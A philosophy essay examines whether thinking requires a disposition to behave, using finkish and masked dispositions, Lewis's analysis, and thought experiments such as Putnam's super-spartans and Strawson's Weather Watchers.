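Most philosophers think the simple conditional analysis of dispositions is wrong, largely because of C. B. Martin. He imagined a machine, the *electro-fink*, that is attached to a dead wire and makes it live as soon as it detects that a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but until then it is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead at the first touch. That wire would not conduct if touched, even though it is live until then. So the conditional can be true when the disposition is absent, and false when it is present.

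One objection concerns timing. If the live wire stays live for an instant after the touch, some current flows and the conditional is true after all. If it goes dead at the moment of contact, the example needs a cause that acts instantly, and perhaps we shouldn't trust our judgment about anything so strange. Lewis (1997) answered in *Finkish Dispositions* that many responses take time. For example, a current takes a while to electrocute someone, and an ordinary circuit breaker can cut it off partway.

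Another objection is that a wire attached to such a machine loses the disposition it would have on its own. Lewis's example of a fragile glass counts against this. A sorcerer who is fond of the glass does nothing to it, but he is resolved to cast a spell the moment anyone strikes it, so that it stops being fragile before it can break. Other glasses from the same production line are exactly like it inside, and they are fragile. Lewis held that things with the same *intrinsic* properties, the ones they have regardless of their surroundings, have the same dispositions if the same laws of nature apply to them. So the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, though it would not break if struck.

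Questions can act like Martin's first machine. Suppose someone asks a man whether there is a prime number between 90 and 100. He has never considered it, but he tries a few divisions and says yes, 97. He would have said so whenever anyone asked, so Schlosser's first attempt at a formula for belief implies that he believed it all along. It seems more accurate to say that the question led him to form the belief.

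### Masks, antidotes and mimics

A fink changes the thing that has the disposition, but a disposition can also be blocked without such a change. Mark Johnston called this masking and gave the example of a fragile glass protected by packing. If someone strikes the parcel, the packing stops the blow from breaking the glass, but the glass keeps the structure that makes it fragile.

Alexander Bird made a similar point about antidotes. A man swallows poison, which begins to kill him, but he takes an antidote and recovers. The poison was disposed to kill, even though swallowing it did not kill him. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes Bird's general definition, that an antidote "has the effect of breaking the causal chain" leading to the response. Philosophers often treat masks and antidotes together because both leave the disposition's causal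 basis intact, although a mask may be in place before anything happens and an antidote may arrive once the process is under way.

In a *mimic*, the response occurs without the disposition. Lewis, who credits the idea to Daniel Nolan, described a Hater of Styrofoam who tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, an actor with an earpiece might answer questions about thermodynamics correctly because a physicist is whispering the answers to him. He would give the right answers if asked, but he has no beliefs about thermodynamics.

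### Lewis's reformed analysis

Martin concluded that we can't explain dispositions in terms of anything simpler. Lewis thought a better conditional might work, and he based his on the disposition's causal basis, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile. A fink removes this basis, so his test is whether the glass would break if someone struck it and it kept that structure for long enough.

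Lewis then had to restrict which properties count.

- **The property must be intrinsic.** Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him will regret it, because he has a very big brother. Having such a brother is not a property that makes Willie himself dangerous. The disposition belongs to the brother.
- **It must help to cause the response.** Otherwise the color of the sorcerer's glass would do, because a glass that would break if struck would also break if struck while keeping its color.
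- **It must not leave out any other contribution from inside the thing.** A glass might have half of what it needs to be fragile and gain the other half only when struck. The half it already has would help to cause the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile yet.

With these restrictions, the analysis comes to this:

An object *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *R* to stimulus *S* if and only if *x* has at *t* some intrinsic property *B* such that, if *x* underwent *S* at *t* and kept *B* until some later time *t*′, *S* and *x*'s having *B* would together be an *x*-complete cause of *x*'s giving *R*.

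An *x*-complete cause includes everything inside *x* that contributes to the response, though it may omit things outside *x*.

This analysis deals with both of Martin's wires. The live wire has free electrons, and it would conduct if it kept them in the right condition while something touched it. The dead wire has no such property until the machine supplies it. But the analysis doesn't deal with masks, because the packed glass would keep its structure and still not break. It also seems to count the styrofoam dish as disposed to break, since the dish's own structure produces the sound that brings the Hater.

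Lewis thought these cases were about how to describe particular dispositions. Perhaps a poison is something disposed to kill when swallowed without its antidote. Perhaps a fragile thing is disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't include an angry man breaking it with his hands. Not all dispositions require a direct and standard process. HIV kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defenses against other infections, and we still call it lethal.

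However, Choi pointed out in 2006 that a defender of the simple analysis can make the same move, saying that the sorcerer's glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck with no sorcerer around. Martin's examples then give no reason to prefer Lewis's analysis. The move is also hard to reconcile with Lewis's own principle that things that are alike inside have the same dispositions. An unpacked glass is surely disposed to break when struck, so a packed glass that is exactly the same inside should be too.

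In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn objects that nobody could list everything that might prevent a glass from breaking, and that we don't try to when we call it fragile. Even a complete list might not help, because if the laws of nature leave some things to chance, the same glass could break on one occasion and survive on another in exactly the same conditions.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose instead that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the stimulus occurs. On their view, a packed glass is fragile because it would break in enough of the possible cases where someone strikes it, and in most of those cases it is not packed. It is hard to say what a proportion is when there are infinitely many cases and some should count for more than others. In *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, Gebharter (2021)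 judged that no conditional account yet handled all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

A defender of the disposition claim doesn't need a perfect definition of a disposition. She can use the idea, shared by Lewis and most of his critics, that a disposition usually lasts as long as its causal basis does. But she can't use Lewis's formula unchanged, because it wrongly implies that Smith wasn't disposed to answer questions. If someone had questioned him and his brain, nerves and muscles had all stayed as they were, he would still have said nothing. She must either treat curare as a mask or say that he was disposed to answer if questioned without curare in his blood.

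### Dispositions that nobody triggers

A disposition that has never had an occasion to show itself is different from one that is blocked. Suppose a hermit has noticed that the river by his hut floods after warm winters. Nobody ever asks him about it, he has no reason to mention it, and he dies without having acted on it. Nothing prevented him from speaking, and if a traveler had asked whether the river floods, he would have said so.

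A disposition can help make a belief real even if it is never shown. Early attempts to define dispositions had trouble with such cases. Rudolf Carnap's rule for "soluble" was that *if* a thing is put in water, it is soluble just in case it dissolves. This doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that is never put in water is soluble, and a similar rule for belief wouldn't determine whether the hermit has the belief. The causal basis fills the gap, because the sugar lump has a certain structure now, and the hermit's brain has kept a record of those winters, whether or not anyone ever tests either.

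A question would have gotten an answer from the hermit but not from Smith, and this difference doesn't depend on whether anyone asks. As Turyn points out, bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. Similarly, if Smith's colleagues had said nothing to him, the curare would still have masked his readiness to answer, even though nothing would have triggered it.

### The finkish thinker

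Martin's reversed machine has a counterpart for thought, in which a woman adds up a column of figures in her head while a machine in the next room monitors her. If anyone asks her for the total, the machine will shut down the brain activity that is doing the sum before she can answer. Nobody asks, so the machine never acts and she finishes the sum.

She was surely thinking. The machine did nothing, and her brain went through the same steps as it would have in another woman doing the same sum with no machine nearby. But if thinking required a disposition to answer, and the simple analysis were true, she wouldn't have been thinking while the machine was on, and someone could have started her thinking by unplugging an idle machine in another room. Lewis's analysis avoids this result, because she would have given the total if she had been asked and her brain had kept working.

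So the disposition claim can allow for her, but only if a thinker can be disposed to answer questions even when no question would ever get an answer. If the machine had been there since her birth, ready to interrupt every thought she was about to express in any way, she could have thought all her life without expressing anything. If such a life is possible, even the looser performance claim is false, since it requires every thinker to express a thought at some time.

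Dreams come close to being real cases of thought whose dispositions to behave are blocked or removed. Muscle paralysis during sleep (atonia) blocks the movements a dream disposes the sleeper to make. A question loud enough to reach her would probably wake her, ending the thought before she could act on it. She would keep her lasting beliefs, though, and could still express those.

The table compares the cases. Its second question is whether behavior would follow if someone asked the thinker about the thought and circumstances were otherwise unchanged.

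| Thinker | Does the causal basis remain? | Would behavior follow? | Does the disposition survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith under curare | Yes, in his brain, nerves and muscles | No, not until the drug wears off | Yes, but the drug masks it |
| A patient with an intact brain and a severed motor pathway | Yes in the brain, but only partly in the whole person | No | Perhaps in the brain, but not in the whole person |
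| A woman dreaming in REM sleep that she has missed a train | Probably, while the dream lasts | No, because she doesn't hear the question or it wakes her | Probably, until she wakes |
| The hermit whom nobody questions | Yes | Yes | Yes, though nothing triggers it |
| The finkish thinker | Yes, until someone asks | No | Yes, until someone asks |

### Whether the disposition belongs to the brain or the person

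The patient with the severed pathway is the difficult case, and she matters most because she resembles people with ALS or a brainstem stroke. Suppose every nerve that could carry a command from her brain to her muscles has been cut, but her brain is otherwise like a healthy speaker's.

It is natural to say that the disposition to speak belongs to the whole person, because the person does the speaking, not the brain. Schlosser notes that a person's disposition may still have its basis in only some of her parts. For instance, someone's disposition to fall asleep when tired doesn't depend on his toes. A defender of the disposition claim might argue that the patient is disposed to speak because of her brain alone, and that the cut only prevents her from doing so.

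But speech depends on nerves in a way that sleep doesn't depend on toes. A piano with felt between its hammers and strings is still disposed to sound when someone presses the keys, though the felt masks this disposition. A piano without strings has no such disposition, even if its keys work. Curare is like the felt because it leaves the nerves and muscles in place and wears off, whereas cutting the nerves is more like removing the strings.

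Lewis's restriction on partial causes supports this. If a surgeon were ready to reconnect the patient's nerves the moment anyone asked her a question, she would answer when asked, and her brain would help to cause the answer. But the nerves are inside her too, so her brain is only part of the cause within her, and she isn't disposed to speak until the surgeon acts. The proportion account seems to give the same result, because her nerves start out severed in every case in which someone asks her something.

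If the disposition belongs to the brain, the cut is outside the thing that has it. Turyn points out that a wrapped glass is disposed to break, but the glass and its wrapping, taken as one object, are not. The brain is like the glass, and the whole patient is like the glass with its wrapping. By Lewis's principle, her brain has the same dispositions as an exactly similar brain in a healthy speaker, so the cut only masks them.

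Jennifer McKitrick denies that this principle holds for every disposition. A standard example, from Sydney Shoemaker, is a key disposed to open his front door. If he changes the lock, the key no longer has this disposition, although the key itself has not changed. Some philosophers reply that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, which it keeps. McKitrick thinks this reply fails, and she gives further examples, including weight, visibility and vulnerability. An astronaut weighs less on the moon without any change in her body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts her conclusion that some dispositions are *extrinsic*, meaning they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. Park (2017) rejects it in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, partly because an object would seem to have dispositions even if it were the only thing in the world.

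If McKitrick is right, a brain could lose a disposition when someone cuts a nerve outside it. The cut would remove the brain's disposition to move this particular mouth, which is like the key's disposition to open Shoemaker's door. But the brain would still be disposed to move whatever mouth is properly connected to it, just as a key can be disposed to open a type of lock. Both descriptions seem legitimate, so McKitrick's examples don't refute the disposition claim, but its defender must say which disposition thinking requires.

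The German patient with ALS could think after he had lost the nerve cells he needed for speech. He is a counterexample to the view that thinking requires a disposition of the whole person to speak or move, and to the view that it requires a disposition of the brain to move the body it is actually in. A defender of the claim that thinking requires a disposition to behave therefore has to say that the patient needed a brain disposed to produce outward behavior if something carried its signals.

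His spelling is some evidence that he had a disposition to express his thoughts. He changed the tone at the first attempt, which suggests that the electrodes gave an outlet to an existing tendency rather than creating one. Spelling through a computer is not the standard way of expressing a thought, but a virus can be lethal by an indirect route, and a brain can presumably be disposed to express its thoughts indirectly too. However, if the triggering condition can include enough extra equipment, this defense implies that almost anything is disposed to speak.

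Even the brain's disposition could disappear if an injury destroyed the connections between a person's thoughts and the areas that plan and start movement. The damage McDonough describes in some unresponsive patients may do this, but nobody has shown that a patient who passed a brain test had lost every such disposition. If one had, the disposition claim would be false of her, but the kind claim might still be true.

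The reason involves an older dispute about what a disposition is. David Armstrong held that a disposition is the same thing as its causal basis, so that the fragility of a glass is its molecular structure. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson held that it is the further property of having some basis or other, since different fragile things break because of different structures. Someone who prefers Armstrong's approach could identify a belief with the brain state that normally leads people to say and do certain things. That state might survive an injury that cut it off from everything it normally causes. The patient would then have the belief because of what such states do in other people, or what hers used to do, and not because of anything she was still disposed to do.

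## Suppression: thinkers who hide every sign

In most of the cases so far, a drug, a disease, sleep or a machine kept people from showing what they thought. People also hide their thoughts and feelings on purpose. A man with a toothache may chat pleasantly through a wedding lunch without anyone guessing that he is in pain. Behaviorists can account for this case, because he groans when he gets home. But Hilary Putnam imagined people who never let anything show, and his example became one of the best-known objections to behaviorism.

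### The super-spartans

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, built his example in stages, beginning with "super-spartans", adults who have trained for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, sob, clench their fists or sweat. They dislike pain as much as anyone, and hiding it takes great effort of will, but they believe it is important not to show it. If you touch one with a red-hot poker, he tells you in a pleasant voice that he is in intense pain.

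In *Some objections to behaviorism*, Speaks (2006) lists three things a behaviorist could still link to pain: what the adults say, what young children do before their training, and what causes the pain. Putnam tried to rule out all three links.

Someone who relies on the children is claiming that if a species feels pain, its young react to it, even if the adults don't. Putnam doubted that anyone could say which reaction to look for in a species such as Martians. Creatures generally avoid what has hurt them, but they also avoid what disgusts, frightens or bores them, so avoidance alone doesn't identify pain. He then imagined that after millions of years the super-spartans have children who are born speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and believing that one must not show pain. These children may want to cry, but they always stop themselves.

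Next, we persuade one adult to give up the ideology. He begins to wince and groan, and says his pains are no worse than before. A behaviorist who had refused to attribute pain to the species would now have to do so, because one member winces and groans. Putnam found it absurd that attributing pain to the whole species should depend on whether that one man had ever lived.

Changing the causes of pain is easier. We can imagine a species that feels pain only in a magnetic field, which does its members no damage. If they became super-spartans, their pains would lack the usual causes and, apart from what they said, the usual effects.

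Finally, Putnam imagined an "X-world" where people have been super-spartans for so long that they suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know what the word "pain" means. An X-worlder in pain says nothing and her face doesn't change, but she may still think to herself that the pain is intolerable, that she will scream if it lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace her family.

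### Putnam's argument

By the 1960s, Putnam thought, no philosopher still believed that we could translate all talk about the mind into talk about behavior. He was attacking a weaker view, that some statement about behavior follows from "she is in pain" because of what "pain" means. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If behaviorism is true, "she is in pain" implies, because of what "pain" means, some statement about how she behaves or at least normally or probably behaves.
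2. X-worlders are sometimes in pain, but no such statement is true of them.
3. The description of the X-world contains no hidden contradiction.
4. So "she is in pain" implies no such statement, and behaviorism is false.

Putnam supported step 3 by comparing pain to a disease, as he had in arguing against Malcolm about dreams. If "multiple sclerosis" means the disease that normally causes certain symptoms, we can describe a world, perhaps a colder one, in which the disease doesn't cause them.

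"Pain" might mean the feeling that people normally show by wincing or saying "ouch". If so, many people who have been in pain must have winced at some time. But it doesn't follow that people could be in pain only if somebody had winced. Putnam warned against confusing the conditions for talking about pain with those for its existence. His warning also applies to the argument about language that Place found in Ryle.

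A man can have polio without knowing it, but he can't have a severe pain without knowing it. This difference might seem to help the behaviorist, because perhaps a sincere report of pain guarantees that the speaker is in pain. Putnam replied that this helps only if we can define sincerity in terms of behavior. He preferred the explanation that a person who can't tell her situation from being in pain is in pain, whereas someone can hallucinate a pink elephant when there is no elephant.

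The comparison with diseases shows that a cause can exist without its usual effects. Pain could still be a disposition, though, because a disposition may also be a cause. If Armstrong was right that a glass's fragility is its molecular structure, then fragility helps cause the glass to break, and a glass that never breaks can still be fragile. Pain might similarly be an inner state that disposes people to wince.

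### Whether anyone could detect the pain

A critic could say that the X-world only seems to make sense. If X-worlders act exactly like people who have never felt pain, perhaps nobody could ever find out that they feel it, and a claim that nobody could test is meaningless or at least absurd. Putnam didn't accept that untestable claims are meaningless, but he also argued that scientists could test this one by examining X-worlders' brains instead of their behavior.

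Suppose a certain spike of electrical activity accompanies pain in every human tested. Putnam admitted that finding the same spike in X-worlders would not be enough to show that they feel pain, because their brains might be different and a spike could have almost any cause. He therefore imagined that scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains, learn to decode them into people's unspoken thoughts, and check the results against what people are actually thinking. When the scientists then pick up V-waves from X-worlders, the same fairly simple code turns these into coherent English about unbearable pain, which could hardly happen by chance.

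A behaviorist might suggest that the X-worlders are producing false V-waves as a joke. But if their brains are just like ours, they would have to do so by some unknown means, and the simpler theory that the waves are genuine already fits everything we have observed. Putnam compared the case to detecting cadmium in the sun from the spectral lines in sunlight. We can do this without first heating cadmium on the sun to check that the lines indicate cadmium there too.

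Putnam also considered evidence against X-worlders being in pain. He imagined that, unlike humans, they also give off "W-waves", which decode into boasts that they feel no pain and are fooling us with the V-waves. We would then have to doubt our theory, and might decide that X-worlders don't think with their brains alone. Putnam was therefore not just redefining pain as a brain state.

Owen's tennis test depends on a similar inference. Like Putnam's scientists, his team had to start with people who could say what they were thinking. Behavior therefore matters for finding hidden thoughts, but the X-worlders would have been in pain even if nobody had discovered V-waves.

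### From pain to thought

Putnam's example is about pain, and what is true of pain may not be true of thinking, but the X-worlder is also thinking. She judges that the pain is intolerable, predicts that she will scream, considers her family, decides to keep quiet, and never tells anyone about this reasoning.

But it does affect what she does. It is why she keeps her face still and, if a visitor asks, claims not to know what pain is. X-worlders can also express their thoughts on other subjects, so they satisfy the looser performance claim. To refute that claim, we would need people who think it disgraceful to show any thought and who lie motionless from birth to death. Even they would not refute the ability claim, because they could speak but choose not to. Suppression therefore mainly tests the disposition claim.

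An X-worlder's pretence can be total and still be a pretence, because she knows that she is in pain and struggles not to show it. An essay published by the Royal Institute of Philosophy objects to stories about *zombies*, which are physically just like us but have no conscious experience, on the ground that "a total pretence would not be a pretence at all". This is a reasonable worry about zombies, which have nothing to hide, but it doesn't show that no one could pretend as thoroughly as an X-worlder.

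### Two replies

Max Hocutt, in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* (1985), replied that objections like Putnam's misrepresent behaviorism by assuming that a behaviorist must expect everyone in pain to be disposed to moan and groan. According to Hocutt, most behaviorists have claimed only that being in one state of mind rather than another makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. A spartan in pain doesn't have to moan, but he must behave differently from how he does when he isn't in pain.

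This deals easily with the first super-spartans, who tell people when something hurts. It may also deal with X-worlders, since they dislike pain and one of them might leave a painfully hot room early if she could invent another reason for going. Putnam could add that X-worlders never do even this. Then the only difference left between an X-worlder in pain and one who isn't might be that the first would scream if she stopped caring about disgrace. It is unclear whether this means she is disposed to scream now.

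Eric Schwitzgebel thinks it is enough that something is holding the disposition back. He imagines a planet with one small patch of water, whose inhabitants are determined to keep it pure. They have invented membranes that wrap around anything that falls in, and beams that knock stray molecules back into place. A sugar cube never dissolves there, but this doesn't show that solubility isn't a disposition to dissolve. Dispositions show themselves only when nothing interferes, and an X-worlder's desire to hide her pain is an interference. (Schwitzgebel doesn't himself think that pain is a disposition, though he thinks belief is.)

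The comparison with sugar works well against Putnam's claim that "she is in pain" entails no statement about behavior, "not even" one that includes "normally". A behaviorist can say that what is normal in the X-world is not normal for pain, just as what happens in the guarded water is not normal for sugar. But the X-worlder's lifelong wish to hide pain is part of her, whereas the membranes and beams are outside the sugar.

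### Masks inside the thinker

Everyone who accepts masks at all agrees that packing material can mask a glass's fragility. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside a thing can mask or fink the thing's own disposition. If nothing can, Putnam's opponents face a new argument:

1. An X-worlder is sometimes in pain.
2. Something permanent inside her would always stop her from showing it.
3. Nothing is disposed to do what something permanent inside it would always stop it from doing.
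4. So she can be in pain without being disposed to show it.

In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) defend the principle in step 3. They change Lewis's story of the sorcerer so that he casts his spell in advance, giving the glass an inner property that would destroy its fragile structure as soon as anyone struck it. They think this glass is not fragile.

They also describe two men who drink milk. Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds the enzyme to his milk to avoid discomfort. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added lactase is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he is also lactose intolerant but has a built-in antidote.

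Handfield and Bird are willing to make an exception for temporary interference. Michael Fara suggested that someone disposed to get a stomachache from lemons keeps that disposition while milk temporarily protects him, but loses it if an operation permanently improves his digestion. By this standard, during lunch the wedding guest is still disposed to groan, but the X-worlder is not if her wish to hide pain is as permanent as Jim's lactase.

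Choi goes further and denies that dispositions can have internal finks or masks. His example is aluminum, which has the kind of structure that makes metals rust but quickly forms a hard layer of oxide that protects it. If internal masks were possible, he argues, we would have to say that aluminum is disposed to rust, and that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky but its ability to fly masks this.

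In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield develops Choi's suggestion that dispositions, unlike other properties such as shape, can't exist behind a permanent internal barrier. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Choi imagines a triangle with an inner property that would turn it into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners. It is still a triangle until someone does. If pain can also exist behind such a barrier and dispositions can't, then pain is more like a shape than like fragility.

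On the other side, Randolph Clarke recalls a childhood football game in which he broke free of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball. He thinks he had the power to score, and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked it. Lauren Ashwell's example is a berry with poisonous flesh and a skin that nobody can digest. Anyone who swallows it whole is safe, but the berry is still poisonous, since removing the skin would only expose poison that was already there.

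Ashwell (2009) also argues in *Desires and Dispositions* that conflicting desires involve conflicting dispositions to behave. A woman may want coffee because she loves the taste and want to refuse it because she needs to sleep. On this view, the X-worlder is disposed both to scream and to keep quiet.

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, tries to explain why Clarke's example seems acceptable and Choi's bird doesn't. He argues that a disposition is tied to particular circumstances and may be strong or weak. A boy who would score in 30% of his attempts and drop the ball in 20% might count as having both a disposition to score and a disposition to drop the ball. A bird that nearly always flies when unsupported can't also have a strong disposition to fall in the same circumstances, though it may be disposed to fall in a vacuum.

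This proposal doesn't help much with X-worlders, because they always hide their pain. An X-worlder could be disposed to scream only in other circumstances, such as if she no longer thought screaming was shameful.

*Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution* (Johansen 2025) offers a theory that allows for permanent internal masks, which are features of a thing that always stop its disposition from showing. Roughly, a berry with a protective skin is poisonous because its flesh has a property that would cause harm in enough of the possible cases where someone swallowed a thing with that property. Many of those things would have no protective skin. Similarly, an X-worlder, who hides every sign of pain, is disposed to scream if enough possible creatures with her kind of pain would scream.

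Choi objects that such a theory is too generous, because if every grain of rice turned out to contain both a lethal compound and its antidote, rice would count as poisonous. Johansen accepts this, but adds that in everyday talk we care mostly about dispositions that would show themselves in ordinary conditions. This consequence seems tolerable, but it means that the disposition we credit to the X-worlder might never affect what anyone sees her do.

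Putnam's details suggest that X-worlders are disposed to scream. One of them fears that she will scream if the pain goes on, and even the milder super-spartans need a great effort of will to keep still. Johansen describes a man who has resolved to stop rambling when nervous, and who has to keep up his resolve because he is still disposed to ramble. An X-worlder likewise has to hold back something that pushes her toward screaming. Jim's lactase, by contrast, isn't holding anything back. The convert is further evidence, since he began to groan when his beliefs changed, although his pains had not gotten worse. Giving up the ideology seems to have exposed his disposition, as peeling the berry exposes its poison.

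Handfield and Bird could still ask why the disposition to scream, rather than the disposition to stay calm, should be the one that matters for pain. They raise this *privileging problem* for people who explain mistakes in arithmetic by internal masks. If a man is disposed to give the right answer but also, because of his poor memory, to give a wrong one, we need a reason to say that the first disposition shows which rule he is following. We have a fairly good reason in the case of pain, because an X-worlder's urge to scream presumably grows as the pain gets worse and fades as it eases, while her belief that screaming is shameful stays the same whether or not she is in pain.

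The disposition claim would be harder to defend if hiding pain took no effort. Suppose the X-worlders' distant descendants no longer feel any urge to scream, and no change in their beliefs would bring it back. They still hate the pain and think about how long it will last. If this is possible, they have these thoughts without being disposed to show their pain, though they might still be disposed to express the thoughts themselves. To remove that disposition as well, we would have to suppose that nothing could lead them to say what they were thinking.

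## The Weather Watchers, imagined minds with no disposition to behave

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, understand that they live among objects in space, and are deeply interested in the local weather. One of them might see a bank of gray cloud, remember that a similar cloud brought hail the day before, expect more hail and hope for snow instead. If it only drizzles, she is disappointed. She shows none of this, because Weather Watchers don't have the physiology for any kind of behavior, and Strawson adds that they are "not even disposed to behave in any way."

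Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker discuss the case in "Desires without Guises", a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). They point out that Strawson's creatures can't act even in their own minds, since thoughts and feelings happen to them but they can't start one on purpose. The creatures also don't believe they can change the weather. Strawson seems content to leave open whether they have any idea of what acting would be.

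Paralyzed people differ from Weather Watchers because they are still agents, as Tony Milligan notes in *Whimsical Desires* (2007). They are frustrated partly because they are disposed to do things they can't do. The German patient with ALS was ready to use an outlet as soon as researchers gave him one, but a Weather Watcher's brain has never been involved in movement. Weather Watchers also differ from Putnam's X-worlders, who have to hold back a scream, because they have no disposition to scream.

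The Weather Watchers seem to refute even the kind claim, since no member of their species has ever done anything. A supporter of that claim could reply that a Weather Watcher's belief about hail is the same type of state as a human's, and that in humans such beliefs normally affect behavior. But this reply would not work if Weather Watchers were the only thinkers there had ever been, and it would be odd if their ability to think about hail depended on whether people on another planet took shelter from it.

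### Neo-behaviorism

Strawson's target was a view he called *neo-behaviorism*. Few philosophers in the 1990s still held that having a mind consists in being disposed to behave, but Strawson thought many had kept part of that view, sometimes without noticing. As Milligan explains, they treated a desire as inseparable from a disposition to act, where acting means doing something in public and excludes, for example, mental arithmetic. Lauria and Deonna write that most philosophers since Hume have taken desire to be essentially a state that motivates people to act, usually without defending this in detail.

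A functionalist need not make this assumption. Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, criticizes David Armstrong for concentrating on the actions that desires cause, and lists other typical effects. Someone who wants rain tends to notice clouds, to daydream about rain and to be pleased when it comes. All of this could be true of a Weather Watcher. The example therefore counts against theories that give outward behavior a special place among the effects of a mental state, not against every theory that defines mental states by their causes and effects.

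The thought experiment doesn't require souls either, since Weather Watchers are physical things with something like brains. According to the book's description on AbeBooks, Strawson called his position "naturalized Cartesianism", which holds that the mind is wholly physical and that conscious experience is fully real.

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. We can conceive of Weather Watchers without contradicting ourselves.
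2. If we can conceive of them in this way, they are possible.
3. They would think and want things.
4. They would have no disposition to outward behavior.
5. So neither thinking nor wanting requires a disposition to outward behavior.

Putnam, who had invented the super-spartans thirty years earlier, reviewed the book for the London Review of Books. He disagreed with much or all of it but admired its clarity and called its views original. Other critics have questioned each of the first four steps.

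### Whether they would act if they could

The obvious objection to step 4 is that a Weather Watcher who longs for snow would surely do something to make it snow if she could, so perhaps she is disposed to act and lacks only the means. Defenders of the disposition claim said something similar about the German patient.

Milligan points out that dispositions become far too easy to have if anything can count as a triggering condition. He would be disposed to create universes, since he would do so if someone first turned him into a god. Strawson therefore proposed that the triggering conditions for a thing's disposition, in Milligan's words, "cannot include the transformation of that thing into an agent". Under this rule, Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, but a heap of the same chemicals as his body is not, even though it would applaud if someone first assembled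 it into a copy of him.

The rule is plausible, and it gives defenders of the disposition claim the limit they needed on extra equipment. It allows equipment that gives an agent a new way to act, but not equipment that makes something an agent. The German patient needed only a new way to act. For a Weather Watcher to wave, we would have to add an arm, the nerves to move it and whatever turns wanting into trying.

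Döring and Eker nevertheless think that Weather Watchers are disposed to act. In their view, anyone who desires something is disposed to do whatever she takes to help bring it about, and "doing" here includes mental acts. They imagine a Weather Watcher called Wendy, who longs for snow and dislikes rain, and compare two statements:

- If Wendy thought that imagining snow would help to bring snow, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine snow.
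- If Wendy thought that imagining rain would help to bring rain, and if she could make herself imagine things, she would imagine rain.

The first seems true and the second false. The difference comes from what Wendy wants now, so Döring and Eker conclude that she has a disposition to imagine snow, even though that disposition could never manifest.

This raises a technical problem if Wendy's inability is absolute. On the standard theory, which David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, "if A happened, B would happen" is true when, among the possible situations in which A happens, B happens in those most like the actual one. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the statement counts as true whatever B is. Both statements about Wendy would then be true. Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory, but other philosophers have reasons to resist dispositions that could never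 manifest. For example, some want to explain possibility itself in terms of dispositions, and Vetter points out in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* that they can't allow a disposition to do the impossible.

I don't think the dispute about Wendy depends on this problem. Döring and Eker mention that a change in brain chemistry might enable Weather Watchers to perform mental acts. If so, it is possible for Wendy to act, and the first statement can be true and the second false on the standard theory. It would still be unclear whether the first describes a disposition that Wendy has. A walker following a map of a town would turn left at the church, not right, but the map has no tendency to walk. Wendy's longing for snow would similarly guide an agent who had it, and this may be all we learn about her from the first statement.

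Even if Döring and Eker are right, their conclusion does little to support the view that thought requires behavior. They find in Wendy only a disposition to imagine something, which is not outward behavior. We could similarly say that she is disposed to wave her arms, because she wants something and would wave if she were an agent with arms. But if that is enough for a disposition to behave, requiring one for thought rules out hardly any thinker that anyone has imagined.

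Milligan thinks Strawson's rule is not strict enough. Gandhi might have tried to commit mass murder if he had come to believe that murder was desirable and that the time was right. That change would not have turned him into an agent, because he already was one, yet it is absurd to say that he was disposed to murder people. Milligan therefore adds that the triggering conditions can't include changes in a person's beliefs about what is desirable, or about which acts would achieve something they desire.

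The first half of this addition is convincing, but the second half seems too strict. Suppose a thirsty man doesn't know that the flask beside him contains water, but would drink from it if he found out. According to Milligan, he isn't yet disposed to drink from the flask, only to acquire that disposition. Milligan reports that some commentators, including Michael Smith in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998), have treated such distinctions as a quibble. Milligan replies that they matter in ethics, because a person who is disposed to do wrong is worse than one who might become so. That is a good reason to distinguish the two when judging someone's character, but it is odd to deny that a thirsty man is disposed to drink the water beside him. Strawson's own rule already covers the Weather Watchers, but Milligan needs the stricter one for ordinary people who want something they believe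 they can't affect, such as a different past.

### Desires that no action could satisfy

Although Döring and Eker think Wendy has dispositions, they deny that she has desires. They propose this condition:

A person does not desire *p* if she believes of every kind of act that it would not help bring *p* about.

The condition concerns what a person believes, not what she can actually do. She can desire something while unsure whether anything would help, but if she is certain that nothing would, she can only wish for it. We can wish that Mozart had lived into his late seventies, but we can't desire it. Timothy Schroeder imagined an ancient Greek mathematician who badly wants π to be irrational. Döring and Eker say that he too has only a wish, since he knows he can't affect the matter. They note that English marks the difference, because "I wish that he were here" is correct and "I want that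 he were here" is not. But they admit that a grieving person can naturally say "I want him back!"

This condition excludes Weather Watchers who have considered acting and are sure it would be useless, but it doesn't exclude all of them. A Weather Watcher who has no idea what acting is has no beliefs about which acts would fail, so she meets the condition and can desire snow. So can one who wrongly believes that her longing for snow clouds attracts them, though neither is any more capable of behavior than Wendy.

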